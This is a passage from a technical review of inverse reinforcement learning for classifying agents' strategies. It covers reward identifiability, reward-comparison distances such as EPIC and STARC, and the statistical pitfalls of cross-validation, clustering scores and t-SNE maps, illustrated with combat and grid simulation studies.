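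An experimenter can set a simulated agent's discount factor, but not a trader's. Comparing two different agents instead would require knowing that they share a reward, which is often what a classifier is supposed to find out. It is more practical to observe each agent in several environments, but the environments must differ substantially. Cao and colleagues warn that if the equations are nearly redundant, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward.

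A deadline can replace the second environment. Agents behave differently as time runs out, so each time step adds equations about the same reward. If the reward doesn't change over time and the observer knows the payoff at the deadline, Cao and colleagues need two further conditions to recover the reward up to a constant. The agent must be able to reach every state in the same number of steps, and its actions must produce sufficiently varied patterns of time spent in each state. An agent starting from A in the corridor meets both conditions with a deadline of three moves, because it can waste moves by bumping into the wall. However, the observer must estimate a separate policy for each time step, which takes many more runs.

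### What other kinds of evidence leave open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) ask the same question about a wider range of evidence. For each source, they work out which changes to the reward would leave the evidence unchanged, given unlimited data from a single environment.

| Evidence | What it leaves undetermined |
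|---|---|
| An optimal policy that sometimes takes every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| A Boltzmann or entropy-regularised policy with a known noise level | Potential shaping, and how an action's reward is split among its outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons between any two stretches of behaviour | Only the rewards of impossible moves |
| Error-free comparisons between the same stretches | At least the scale of the reward, and the rewards of impossible moves |

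The first row allows many different reward functions. One can pick any value for each state, set the rewards of the optimal actions to match, and give every other action any reward low enough to keep it worse than the optimal ones. If the observer has only trajectories, not the policy itself, the rewards in states that an optimal agent never visits are also almost unconstrained.

The last two rows are correct, though they look reversed, because errors help here for the same reason that noisy choices do. A judge who picks the worse of two options 40% of the time probably sees little difference between them, whereas an error-free ranking does not show how large the difference is. An observer with only a record of behaviour cannot use this method, because it requires asking somebody to compare options.

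How a reward is divided among a move's possible outcomes affects predictions about new environments. If every move along a ledge carries a 5% risk of a fall with a penalty of 20, the average penalty is 1 per move, so the agent acts exactly as it would with a flat penalty of 1 per move and none for falling. If the risk rises to 20%, the average penalty becomes 4 under the first reward but stays at 1 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, wherever the transition probabilities change, one can choose any average reward for the new environment and find a reward function that produces it and still fits the old behaviour perfectly. This weakens the claim that rewards carry over to new settings better than policies do. The result depends on letting the reward vary with the next state, so an analyst can avoid it by assuming that the reward depends only on the current state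 and action, though the observed behaviour can't confirm that assumption.

Some ambiguity about the reward is harmless. Skalse and colleagues compare the ambiguity that remains given the evidence with the ambiguity that is acceptable for the intended use, and the same comparison works for strategies. If the strategy is a property of the policy, all the rewards that fit an agent lead to the same label, so it doesn't matter which one the method returns. It does matter for strategies that differ only in reward, such as being drawn to C and disliking A.

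With several agents the ambiguity grows, because infinitely many games are compatible with a single equilibrium (a set of policies from which no player gains by deviating alone). Fu and colleagues infer each player's reward separately while holding the other players to their observed behaviour, much as Rucker and colleagues did with soldiers. The learned rewards make the observed play an equilibrium, but Fu and colleagues observe that, without further precautions, they can produce bad play against opponents other than those in the data. A soldier's learned reward may therefore describe how to deal with one particular enemy squad. Fu and colleagues also identify games in which the reward is unique, including some auctions.

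### Preferences or mistakes

All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent by a reward R and a planner p, which is any rule for turning a reward into a policy, and the observer sees only the result, π = p(R). Any reward whatsoever then fits any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and returns π. For the agent that walks right along the corridor, the possible explanations include these:

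- it wants to reach C and plans well;
- it wants to stay out of C and plans as if its rewards had the opposite sign;
- it wants nothing and walks right out of habit;
- it likes each step to the right for its own sake and never looks ahead.

Unlike shaping, this ambiguity can survive any number of environments. The first two explanations make identical predictions everywhere.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation leads to the wrong ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward. Any explanation has to generate the policy, and the explanations from habit and from liking each step require little more than that, so they are close to the shortest possible. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward adds only a few symbols. A realistic account of a person is longer because it has to specify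 biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect appeared stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about which choices are irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about what counts as a plausible preference or as good planning, and that observers cannot get these from behaviour alone.

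The argument from simplicity has a good reply. The explanation from habit contains the policy, so it cannot be shorter than the shortest program for the policy. If that program works by combining a real preference with a realistic planner, then the realistic account is the simplest one, however long it is. Ruling this out would take a shorter way of generating human behaviour, and pointing to the complexity of human bias doesn't provide one. The argument also seems to prove too much. One could "explain" the history of the universe by writing all of it into the initial conditions and leaving the laws of physics empty, but few people conclude that simplicity is no guide to the laws.

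A defender can answer that physics probably does have simple laws, whereas a human brain may not contain a separate reward and planner, so the shortest program for its behaviour may not contain them either. This claim about brains is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. The problem of the reversed signs is harder to dismiss, since a difference of a few symbols is very weak evidence of what somebody wants.

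In practice, IRL methods avoid the problem by assuming a planner, usually one that is optimal or makes random errors at a known rate. This assumption affects what the learned reward means. Suppose two agents have the same reward, but one makes Boltzmann choices with reliability α = 10 and the other with α = 2. Behaviour in this model depends only on the product of α and the reward, so an observer who assumes α = 10 for both will infer that the second agent's rewards are a fifth of the first's, and may mistake its carelessness for indifference. Systematic errors are worse than random ones, because a mistake that somebody makes every time looks like a preference. A classifier can still use the difference between the two agents' inferred reward vectors, but the names an analyst gives to the resulting groups may be wrong.

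### Comparing rewards despite the ambiguity

Of these remedies, only observing the agent in several environments adds information about the reward. The others stop arbitrary differences between equivalent rewards from distorting a comparison.

A canonical form is a fixed rule that replaces a reward by one representative of all its shaped versions. Jenner and colleagues construct one from their analogy with physics. Adam Gleave and colleagues had published another in 2021, as part of a distance between rewards known as EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison):

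C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently from fixed distributions, with S and S′ drawn from the same one. If we insert a shaped reward, the terms in Φ cancel. EPIC then computes the correlation between two canonical rewards over a chosen set of moves, which also removes the effects of scale and added constants. One weakness is that the averages may include impossible moves, such as a jump from A straight to C, so the distance can depend on rewards that no agent could collect.

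STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), a later family of distances, avoids this by using the real transition probabilities. One version picks a reference policy, computes its values V₀ under the reward in question, and scores each action by

c(R)(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γV₀(s′) ] − V₀(s)

Each action's score measures how much better or worse the action is than following the reference policy. The last step is to rescale the scores to a total length of 1 and take an ordinary distance.

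With "always go right" as the reference policy in the corridor, the agent that seeks C scores −0.09 for stepping left from A, −0.19 for stepping left from B, and 0 for both moves to the right. Its shaped twin has the same scores. The agent that avoids C scores 0.09 and 0.19 for the moves to the left. After rescaling, the distance between the twins is 0, and the agent that avoids C is at distance 2 from both, the largest possible. Clustering these vectors therefore puts the agents in the right groups.

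Two rewards can have different canonical forms even when the observed behaviour does not distinguish between them. For example, the linear programme's rewards for λ = 0, λ = 1 and λ = 2.5 all came from one agent walking right. Canonical forms would treat the rewards for λ = 0 and λ = 2.5 as the same, but the reward for λ = 1 as different. The distance compares how two rewards rank all policies, while an optimal agent's behaviour shows only which policy ranks first.

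If several rewards make the data equally likely, Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities unchanged from the prior, so which one is most probable depends only on the prior. With a Gaussian prior centred on zero, the most probable among them is the smallest, where size depends on the prior's covariance between states. This makes the choice consistent across agents, but the chosen reward may not be the one the agent actually has.

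*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a similar approach to the entropy-regularised agent. It defines one least-squares representative of the equivalent rewards as the target and proves how accurately finite data can recover it. This helps when comparing agents, because two estimates of the same quantity should converge as the records get longer. The guarantee covers only the representative, and the agent's actual reward may be another of the equivalent rewards.

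### Why the wrong reward can still identify an agent

A classifier can work with inferred rewards that are not the true ones, as long as they differ between strategies and are similar within each strategy, as Qiao and Beling argued for agents that are not rational. A deterministic IRL method returns the same reward vector for the same record of behaviour if the environment model and settings stay fixed.

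An example from Melo and Lopes shows how wrong such a vector can be. In a problem with five states, the true rewards are 0, 0, 1, 0 and 2. The learner sees the agent make one decision, going from state 2 to state 5 rather than state 4. The method caps each state's reward at 1 and picks the reward vector with the highest total that makes this choice better by at least a small margin ε. The result is 1 in every state except state 4, where the reward is lower by ε(1 − γ). This is nearly useless as an account of what the agent values, since every state gets almost the same reward. But if an agent went to state 4 instead, the small deduction would be in state 5, so a classifier could tell the two agents apart without error.

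The formula for the entropy-regularised agent shows that, in general, a method that uses a fixed v returns a "reward" that is the policy on a different scale. If v is always zero, the method returns r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s). Any other fixed v adds the same numbers to every agent's vector, as long as all agents have the same transition probabilities and γ.

A change of scale can still affect a classifier. If one agent takes an action 1% of the time and another takes it 2% of the time, the frequencies differ by 0.01, but with λ = 1 the logarithms differ by 0.69. Between 50% and 51%, the same difference in frequency changes the logarithm by only 0.02. A distance-based classifier therefore gives far more weight to rare actions when its inputs are rewards. This helps if strategies differ in what agents almost never do, such as a retreating squad that hardly ever advances, but it hurts if the record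 is short, because estimates of rare actions then depend on a few events and the logarithm magnifies their errors. So when rewards classify strategies better than action frequencies in a fixed environment, the reason may be the scale or the smoothing from a prior, rather than that the method has discovered what the agents want.

This no longer holds if the method starts from a random point for each agent. Abbeel and Ng's projection method can return different weights from different starting policies, and methods that train a neural network usually begin with random weights. Suppose that, for every agent in the corridor, the method returns the correct reward shaped by a random potential φ on B, where φ has a standard deviation of 10. Agents that seek C then have vectors (0.9φ, 1 − φ), and agents that avoid it have (0.9φ, −1 − φ). The random part has a standard deviation of about 13 along its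 direction, while the two types are only 2 apart. A clustering algorithm set to find two groups would therefore mostly sort the agents by φ rather than by whether they seek or avoid C.

A classifier trained on labelled agents, such as logistic regression, can learn a combination that cancels φ. The first number plus 0.9 times the second is 0.9 for every agent that seeks C and −0.9 for every agent that avoids it. In a larger environment there may be a random potential for every state, and finding the combinations that cancel these potentials takes many more labelled agents. Fixing the starting point takes no extra work and removes this source of noise. Converting the vectors to a canonical form before clustering also removes it.

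## How are classifiers, clusters and maps used and checked?

To compare rewards with behaviour, experimenters usually compute two vectors for each agent or episode, one from its behaviour and one from its inferred reward, and give both the same strategy label. They then run both sets of vectors through the same classifier, clustering algorithm or plotting method and compare the results. Rucker and colleagues used all three methods on 36 simulated matches, in which the squad under study had orders to assault in 12, to flank in 13 and to fall back in 11. With so few matches, a difference between two scores may be due to chance. Even a real difference may have little to do with strategy.

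### Classifiers

A classifier learns a rule from labelled vectors and applies it to new ones. Rucker and colleagues used support vector machines (SVMs). An SVM separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin on either side, but allows some examples on the wrong side at a penalty. A kernel allows the boundary to be curved. Because each SVM handles only two classes, they trained one for each pair of orders.

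Qiao and Beling used an SVM, k-nearest neighbours, Fisher discriminant analysis and logistic regression. K-nearest neighbours gives a new agent the most common label among the k training agents most like it. Fisher discriminant analysis finds the direction along which the classes are far apart relative to their spread, and logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the vector's entries into a probability. An advantage that appears with all four is less likely to be a quirk of one classifier. For example, nearest neighbours uses raw distances between vectors, while logistic regression can learn to ignore an entry that contains only noise.

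A classifier must be tested on examples it did not learn from. In k-fold cross-validation, the experimenter divides the agents into k groups, trains on all but one group, tests on the group left out, and repeats this until every group has been tested. Qiao and Beling used ten groups. Rucker and colleagues used leave-one-out, the extreme version with one example per group, training 36 times on 35 matches and testing each time on the remaining one.

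Accuracy is the share of test cases that the classifier gets right. A confusion matrix gives more detail by counting how often each true class received each label. In the combat study, the matrices show that classifying from rewards worked better than classifying from behaviour for assaults and fallbacks but not for flanking, a difference that can't be seen in the overall accuracy. Accuracy also has to be compared with a baseline. A random guess among three orders is right 33% of the time, and always answering "flank" is right in 13 of the 36 matches, or 36%.

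Leave-one-out cross-validation can distort even such a simple baseline. If there were two classes of 18 matches each, holding out one match for testing would leave its class in the minority, 17 to 18. A rule that always predicts the more common class in the training set would then score 0%.

Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) show in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* that real classifiers have the same problem. They generated random features and labels and scored the classifiers by the chance that a positive case ranks above a negative one, which should be 0.5 on such data. Logistic regression averaged 0.23. When the data contain little signal, its predictions stay close to the average label of the training set, and that average always shifts away from the held-out label. Random forests and nearest neighbours were much less affected, at 0.48 each.

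On 49 real datasets, Austin and colleagues found that the distortion was largest where the classifier was weak and mostly absent where it was strong. Leave-one-out may therefore exaggerate the advantage of a good representation over a mediocre one. It is unclear how far this applies to the accuracy of a three-class SVM, because their score pools predictions across folds in a way that accuracy does not. They correct the distortion by also dropping a random training case of the opposite class each time, which keeps the class balance constant. With three orders, one could drop a match from each of the two orders that the held-out match does not belong to, which would leave 10, 11 and 12 matches from the three orders in every training set.

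### Leakage and tuning

Leakage means that information about the test cases gets into the training. It often happens when one agent supplies several records. Suppose ten traders each supply fifty days of orders, and the experimenter assigns days to folds at random. Almost every test day then has other days by the same trader in the training set. A classifier can do well by recognising the trader's habits, without learning anything about the strategies traders share. Keeping all of a trader's days in one fold prevents this. If an animal's behaviour changes with the day's lighting or the age of the equipment, whole recording sessions should stay together too.

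Trying many settings and reporting the best one causes a similar problem. Suppose an analyst has 36 matches with three equally common orders and tries 20 settings whose predictions are independent and no better than chance. Each setting gets 12 matches right on average, but the best of the 20 gets about 17, an apparent accuracy of 48%. The analyst can avoid this by choosing the settings through a further round of cross-validation inside each training set, so that the test cases don't affect the choice.

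The same applies to decisions made before the classifier runs, such as the choice of features or IRL method. Rucker and colleagues tried several ways of estimating a squad's average behaviour and kept the one that seemed, on inspection, to give the best rewards. They also used this estimate as the behavioural vector, so choosing it by looking only at the rewards may have favoured the rewards over the behavioural vector. The effect could be small, but we can't judge its size from the published scores.

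### Is the difference larger than chance?

A permutation test checks whether a representation contains any information about the strategy. The experimenter repeatedly shuffles the labels among the agents, reruns the whole procedure, including any tuning, and records the score. If 4 of 999 shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. The shuffled runs use the same cross-validation as the real run, so a bias such as the one in leave-one-out affects both. If agents have several records each, all of an agent's records should get the same shuffled label.

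In the combat study, the accuracies of 61% for behaviour and 72% for rewards correspond to 22 and 26 matches out of 36. Rucker and colleagues give no test or interval. Guessing with a 36% chance of being right each time would produce 22 or more matches in about two of every thousand sets of 36 guesses, so both representations probably contain some information about the orders. It is much less certain that one contains more than the other. Treating the matches as independent gives overlapping 95% intervals of roughly 45% to 75% for behaviour and 56% to 84% for rewards.

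Even those intervals are probably too narrow. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) explain in *Cross-validation* that the errors in different folds are correlated because every case is used for both training and testing. The usual formula ignores this correlation. In their example, with 90 cases and 1,000 features, intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and had to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve the intended rate.

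Their remedy, nested cross-validation, repeats the whole cross-validation on parts of the data to measure how much its estimate varies. (The same name is often used for a different procedure, tuning inside the training folds.) It takes a lot of computing because each repeat requires many model fits. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) is about speeding it up. The extra computing is less of a problem here because IRL is usually the slow step, and it need not run again for each fold when it uses only one agent's record at a time.

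Bates and colleagues also prove that, for linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of models trained on other datasets of the same size, rather than the error of the particular model fitted to the data. That average suits a comparison of representations quite well, since the aim is to find which one generally works better with this much data.

Two overlapping intervals do not settle the comparison, however, because both classifiers saw the same matches. McNemar's test uses this pairing. It ignores the cases that both classifiers got right or both got wrong, and counts the b cases that only the first got right and the c cases that only the second got right. If the classifiers are equally good, b and c should differ only by chance, and

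(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. For an example in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018), where the counts are 25 and 15, the formula gives 2.0 and a p-value of about 0.15.

When there are few disagreements, it is better to calculate the p-value exactly, treating each disagreement as a fair coin toss under the null hypothesis. In the combat study, the reward-based classifier was right in four more matches than the behaviour-based one. The p-value would be lowest if those four matches were the only disagreements, and even then it would be 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. If the reward-based classifier alone were right in eight matches and the behaviour-based one alone in four, it would be 0.39. The actual value is unknown because the published confusion matrices do not show which matches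 the classifiers disagreed on.

The exact test tends to be too cautious, so *Large-Scale Online Semantic Indexing of Biomedical Articles* (2017) uses a "mid-P" version when there are fewer than 20 disagreements. This version subtracts the probability of the observed split once from the two-sided p-value. Even with this adjustment, the p-value in the most favourable case for rewards is 0.0625. If the real split was eight to four, about 120 matches with the same proportions would be needed to bring the p-value below 0.05. The combat study is therefore at best suggestive evidence that rewards beat behaviour.

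Repeated cross-validation does not solve this, because the extra tables of disagreements it produces come from the same cases. *Block-regularized 5×2 Cross-validated McNemar's Test for Comparing Two Classification Algorithms* (2023) splits the data in half five times, which gives ten correlated tables, and combines them into one "effective" table that accounts for the correlation. Researchers with a simulator can generate new agents instead. Qiao and Beling averaged their grid results over 100 replications, but researchers studying people or animals rarely have that option.

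### Clustering

Clustering groups agents without using their labels, and analysts use the labels only to score the result. K-means starts with k centres, assigns each agent to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its agents, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. This reduces the total squared distance from agents to their centres, but the result can depend on the starting centres, so analysts normally run it several times and keep the result with the smallest total. K-means works best on compact groups of similar size, and an entry measured on a large scale can dominate the distances.

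Agglomerative clustering starts with each agent in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. The linkage rule determines how the distance between clusters is measured. Single linkage uses the distance between their nearest members, and complete linkage uses the distance between their farthest. Suppose five agents are described by the numbers 0, 4, 10, 18 and 27. When two clusters remain, single linkage gives {0, 4, 10, 18} and {27}, because the widest gap between neighbouring agents is the one between 18 and 27. Complete linkage gives {0, 4} and {10, 18, 27}.

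A dendrogram draws these merges as a tree, with the height of each join showing the distance between the clusters it merges. For complete linkage, the joins are at heights 4, 8, 17 and 27. Cutting the tree at a height of 20 leaves two clusters, and cutting it at 10 leaves three. A large gap between successive joins suggests a natural place to cut. The left-to-right order of the branches means little, since one can swap the two sides of any join.

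Rucker and colleagues used complete linkage and cut the tree into three clusters because they knew there were three orders. One of the reward clusters contained seven matches with a mixture of orders. These were the only matches in which the two sides had started very close together. The cluster probably reflected a real resemblance, since these matches were chaotic in similar ways, but it did not correspond to a strategy, although an observer without labels might have mistaken it for one.

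### Scoring clusters against known labels

Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so one way to score a clustering is to match clusters to labels as favourably as possible and compute the accuracy. The other common score is normalised mutual information (NMI). If g is the true labelling and c the clustering,

NMI = I(c; g) / { ½ [ H(c) + H(g) ] }

H is the entropy of a labelling, the average number of bits needed to state an agent's label. I(c; g) is the mutual information between the two labellings.

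Suppose there are two groups of ten agents, and each cluster contains nine from one group and one from the other. Both labellings have an entropy of 1 bit. Once the cluster is known, the remaining uncertainty is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits

so the mutual information is 0.53 and the NMI is 0.53, although the accuracy is 90%. For two equal groups and two equal clusters with equal errors, the scores compare as follows.

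| Accuracy | NMI |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 70% | 0.12 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 95% | 0.71 |
| 100% | 1 |

A method can therefore be modestly successful even when its NMI is near zero, and the same gain in accuracy raises NMI more when accuracy is already high.

The measure is also biased towards clusterings with too many groups. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, give the extreme case of an algorithm that puts every object in its own group. This doesn't help to identify the true groups, yet the mutual information reaches its maximum. For the twenty agents above, H(c) would be log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits and the NMI would be 1/2.66 = 0.38, higher than for two clusters that are 80% accurate.

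Random clusters also score above zero on average, because mutual information cannot be negative and small samples produce accidental overlaps. Splitting the twenty agents at random into two groups of ten gives an average score of 0.04. *Resampled Mutual Information for Clustering and Community Detection* (2024) calls adjusted mutual information the best-known correction for such problems. This correction subtracts the score expected from random clusters of the same sizes and rescales the result so that a perfect match still scores 1. The score for the example with nine and one drops only from 0.53 to 0.51, while the score for the twenty single-agent clusters drops to 0.

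Jerdee and colleagues prefer a different correction, based on the information needed to describe how the clusters and true groups overlap. They also divide by the entropy of the true labels alone. In their tests on artificial networks, the usual NMI often gave a higher score to an algorithm that found far too many groups, while both corrected measures gave fairly similar results. The choice of measure matters less when both representations are clustered into the same number of groups. Qiao and Beling compared 400 agents from two classes on the grid, where the score expected by chance is only about 0.002, so this bias can hardly explain a large gap between rewards and behaviour there.

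### Are there any clusters?

K-means returns as many clusters as the analyst requests, whether or not the data contain any. Splitting a single bell-shaped distribution at its mean already removes 64% of the variance in the direction of the split. To check a result, the analyst can simulate agents from a smooth, single-peaked distribution with the same spread and correlations as the real data, cluster them in the same way, and compare the fit. If the clusters fit the real data no better than the simulated data, there is little reason to infer separate strategies.

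The silhouette score helps in choosing the number of clusters. For one agent it is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. An agent with a = 2 and b = 6 scores 0.67. The analyst can average this over all agents for two clusters, three clusters and so on, and choose the number with the highest average. The score needs at least two clusters, so it can't show that one would be better, and the comparison with a smooth cloud remains necessary.

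Separately, the analyst can test whether the clusters are stable by repeatedly drawing, say, 80% of the agents at random, clustering each sample, and checking whether pairs of agents that share a cluster in one sample also share one in the others. Clusters that change with the sample are not worth naming. Stable clusters aren't necessarily strategies, though, because groups based on starting distance or the length of the recording may also be stable. Before naming a cluster, it is sensible to check whether its members share a circumstance like these.

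### Two-dimensional maps

An embedding plots each agent as a point on a page so that a person can look for groups, but every method has to discard some information about the agents.

| Method | What it tries to preserve | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | As much variance as a flat projection can | Share of variance on the plotted axes |
| Metric multidimensional scaling | All distances between pairs | Correlation of original and plotted distances |
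| t-SNE | Each point's near neighbours | Share of neighbours kept, at several settings |

Principal component analysis (PCA) projects the data onto perpendicular axes, ordered by how much variance each captures. It is easy to interpret, but the first two axes may capture little of the variance. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) gives examples in which they capture 49% for a set of mouse brain cells but under 7% for a set of text paragraphs. Agents that overlap in a two-axis plot may therefore be far apart on the third axis. The direction with the most variance may also have nothing to do with strategy. For example, if an IRL method adds a random potential to each agent's reward, PCA will show mainly the potential.

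Multidimensional scaling (MDS) places the points so that distances on the page match the original distances as closely as possible. It needs only a table of distances, so it can use a distance measure designed for rewards. When the vectors have very many entries, the distances tend to become similar, and the map becomes a disc with little visible structure. MDS can also bend a simple gradient into a horseshoe, a shape that de Bodt and colleagues warn has no scientific meaning.

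#### How t-SNE works

t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) turns distances into probabilities. If dᵢⱼ is the distance between agents i and j, then j's probability of being i's neighbour is

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

with k running over all the agents other than i. The width σᵢ differs between agents. t-SNE sets it so that each agent has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, which the user chooses through a setting called perplexity. It then averages the two directions to get one similarity for each pair, defines similarities on the page in proportion to 1/(1 + distance²), and moves the points until the two sets of similarities match as well as possible.

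Cluster sizes in a t-SNE map are unreliable because the width σ varies. If one group of agents is ten times as spread out as another, σ is also about ten times as large there, so the probabilities are the same and t-SNE draws the two groups at similar sizes.

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) gives another reason why gaps between clusters on a t-SNE map are unreliable. Adding a constant C to every squared distance doesn't change the map, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction t-SNE uses to compute similarities by exp(−C/2σᵢ²), which cancels. Suppose agents are at distance 1 from members of their own group and 3 from members of the other. Adding 100 to the squared distances, 1 and 9, gives distances of 10.05 and 10.44. The silhouette score falls from 0.67 to 0.04, but t-SNE can still draw the same two well-separated clusters.

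This happens if each agent's vector gets an extra entry that is zero for every other agent. A reward vector with an entry for every state, many of them mostly noise, may be similar. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring such noise can be useful, since it may reveal real groups. But a wide gap on the map does not show that the groups are far apart in the original vectors.

They also prove that two datasets can have almost identical distances between their points and yet produce completely different maps. In one demonstration, they drew 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions. Adding a single point at the centre made the two clusters disappear from the t-SNE map but not from the PCA plot. t-SNE also hides outliers. In a sample of 5,050 users of a financial service, it mixed the 50 fraudulent users with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart. t-SNE is therefore unreliable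 for finding an agent with an unusual strategy.

#### Checking a map

*FUnc-SNE* (2025) notes that changing the perplexity can tear a t-SNE map in different places, and advises treating any one map as partly correct and possibly misleading. Different starting positions can also produce different arrangements. An analyst should redraw the map with several perplexities and random seeds, and trust only the groupings that persist. With 36 matches, a perplexity of 30, a common default, would make nearly every match a neighbour of every other.

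de Bodt and colleagues score maps in two ways. The local score is the share of each point's ten nearest neighbours that are still among its ten nearest on the page. The global score is the correlation between original and plotted distances. Across their four datasets, t-SNE had the best local scores, while PCA and MDS had the best global ones. In a small study the local score needs a baseline, since a random arrangement of 36 matches would keep 10/35, or 29%, of the neighbours.

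The authors also recommend colouring the points by other known facts about each case. In the combat study, colouring by starting distance would have been a quick way to look for the effect of the matches that began at close range. They advise clustering the original vectors and then displaying the result on the map, because an algorithm that clustered the map's points would pick up the map's distortions.

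Rucker and colleagues saw slightly better separation of the orders in their t-SNE map of rewards than in their map of behaviour. They also noticed that flanking lay between assault and fallback, which they thought made sense because flanking mixes advances and retreats. They warned that such plots need care, and that applies here because the relative positions of t-SNE clusters may mean nothing. Comparing the average distances between the three groups of reward functions would be a better test of whether flanking lies between the other two.

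*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), which covers biology, chemistry, physics and business, found that researchers often use maps to confirm hypotheses as well as to explore data, in ways that may produce false interpretations. De Bodt and colleagues regard a map as a source of hypotheses that need testing by other means. In a comparison of rewards and behaviour, a prettier map is weak evidence, and the classifier and clustering scores should count for more.

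### Checks that rewards need

Behavioural vectors are usually simple sums and averages, but a reward vector depends on choices built into the algorithm that produces it, so it needs some additional checks.

The algorithm in the combat study starts from a random reward and explores randomly during planning, so its results can vary between runs. To measure this variation, an experimenter can run IRL ten times for each agent, with a different random seed each time, and compare the spread within agents with the differences between them. If two runs on one agent differ as much as runs on two different agents, the learned rewards mostly reflect the seed. Repeating the classification with each set of rewards would also show whether a figure such as 72% is typical or lucky.

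An experimenter can test whether IRL recovers the true reward by simulating agents with a known reward and generating trajectories that match the real study's in number and length. Qiao and Beling knew their grid agents' rewards, and they attribute the success of their Gaussian-process method to more accurate reward estimates. However, the scores they report are for clustering and classification, and do not measure how close the inferred rewards were to the true ones. Simulating agents that break the method's assumptions, for instance by making systematic mistakes, is also useful because real agents will probably break them too.

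The experimenter should repeat the clustering with a distance that ignores shaping, such as EPIC or STARC. If the groups disappear, they came from arbitrary differences between equivalent rewards. Differences in scale can also distort the clustering, even where shaping does not. In the combat study's algorithm, the size of each new reward function equals the remaining gap between the squad's behaviour and the running blend of earlier policies. This gap shrinks from round to round, so a reward chosen in a late round is smaller than one chosen early, even if both express the same preferences. The published algorithm does not rescale the rewards, but dividing each one by its size would remove this difference.

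If the reward describes what the agent wants, planning with it should reproduce behaviour that was not used to infer it. To test this, the experimenter can infer the reward from some of an agent's runs, compute a policy from it, and measure how much probability the policy gives to the actions in the remaining runs. A table of the agent's past action frequencies provides a baseline, and runs from new starting positions make the test harder. If a reward fails this test, the experimenter has little reason to describe it as the agent's goal. Rucker and colleagues used a much weaker check, comparing one soldier's planned and recorded paths by eye.

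The behavioural vector should have the same features and environment model as IRL, so that any advantage of rewards cannot be due to extra information. On the grid, Qiao and Beling gave the transition probabilities to their IRL methods but not to their behavioural vectors. They tried to strengthen these vectors with PCA, keeping between 10 and 90 components of the feature expectations, but found no significant change. PCA cannot supply the missing transition probabilities because it only transforms information already in the vectors.

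A stronger baseline would be the agent's feature expectation minus that of a random policy in the same environment. This uses the model without inferring any preferences. If the projection method starts from that random policy, its first set of weights is exactly this difference, so comparing the difference with the final reward would show how much the later rounds of IRL contribute. In the combat game, the subtraction would also remove some of the effect of starting distance, because a soldier moving at random starts just as close to the enemy as the real one did.

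## Which works better when the strategy was set in advance?

In a simulation, the experimenter assigns each agent its strategy, so the inferred strategy can be checked against the true one. Qiao and Beling ran such tests with agents on a grid and with simulated interviewers, and Rucker and colleagues ran one with squads of soldiers. In most of these comparisons, methods using learned rewards scored higher than methods using observed behaviour. But the behavioural descriptions were fairly weak, and simple improvements might have closed much of the gap.

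### Six moves on a grid

Qiao and Beling simulated 400 agents on their ten-by-ten grid, 200 in each of two classes. Every run began on the same square, and the record stopped after six moves. They kept the runs short because an agent that reaches its destination every time is easy to classify from where it ends up. They described each agent in four ways and used k-means to sort the agents into two clusters. The table gives some of the NMI scores, averaged over 100 replications.

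| Runs per agent | Feature expectation | Feature trajectory | Projection IRL | Gaussian-process IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| 8 | 0.011 | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.093 |
| 16 | 0.018 | 0.001 | 0.017 | 0.775 |
| 40 | 0.036 | 0.046 | 0.039 | 0.812 |
| 100 | 0.043 | 0.128 | 0.048 | 0.815 |
| 200 | 0.050 | 0.165 | 0.050 | 0.815 |

With two clusters of equal size, an NMI of 0.775 corresponds to placing about 96% of agents in the right cluster, and 0.018 to about 58%. The feature trajectory's best score, 0.165, corresponds to about 73%. These conversions are rough because each score is an average over replications.

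The Gaussian-process score jumps between 8 and 16 runs. K-means tends to split data along the direction of greatest variation, so it can miss a real difference between classes when something else varies more. More runs make the reward estimates less noisy, and at some point the difference between the classes probably became the largest source of variation. A k-means score near zero therefore doesn't show that a description lacks information about the class. Qiao and Beling also trained four kinds of classifier on the labelled agents, and IRL did better there too.

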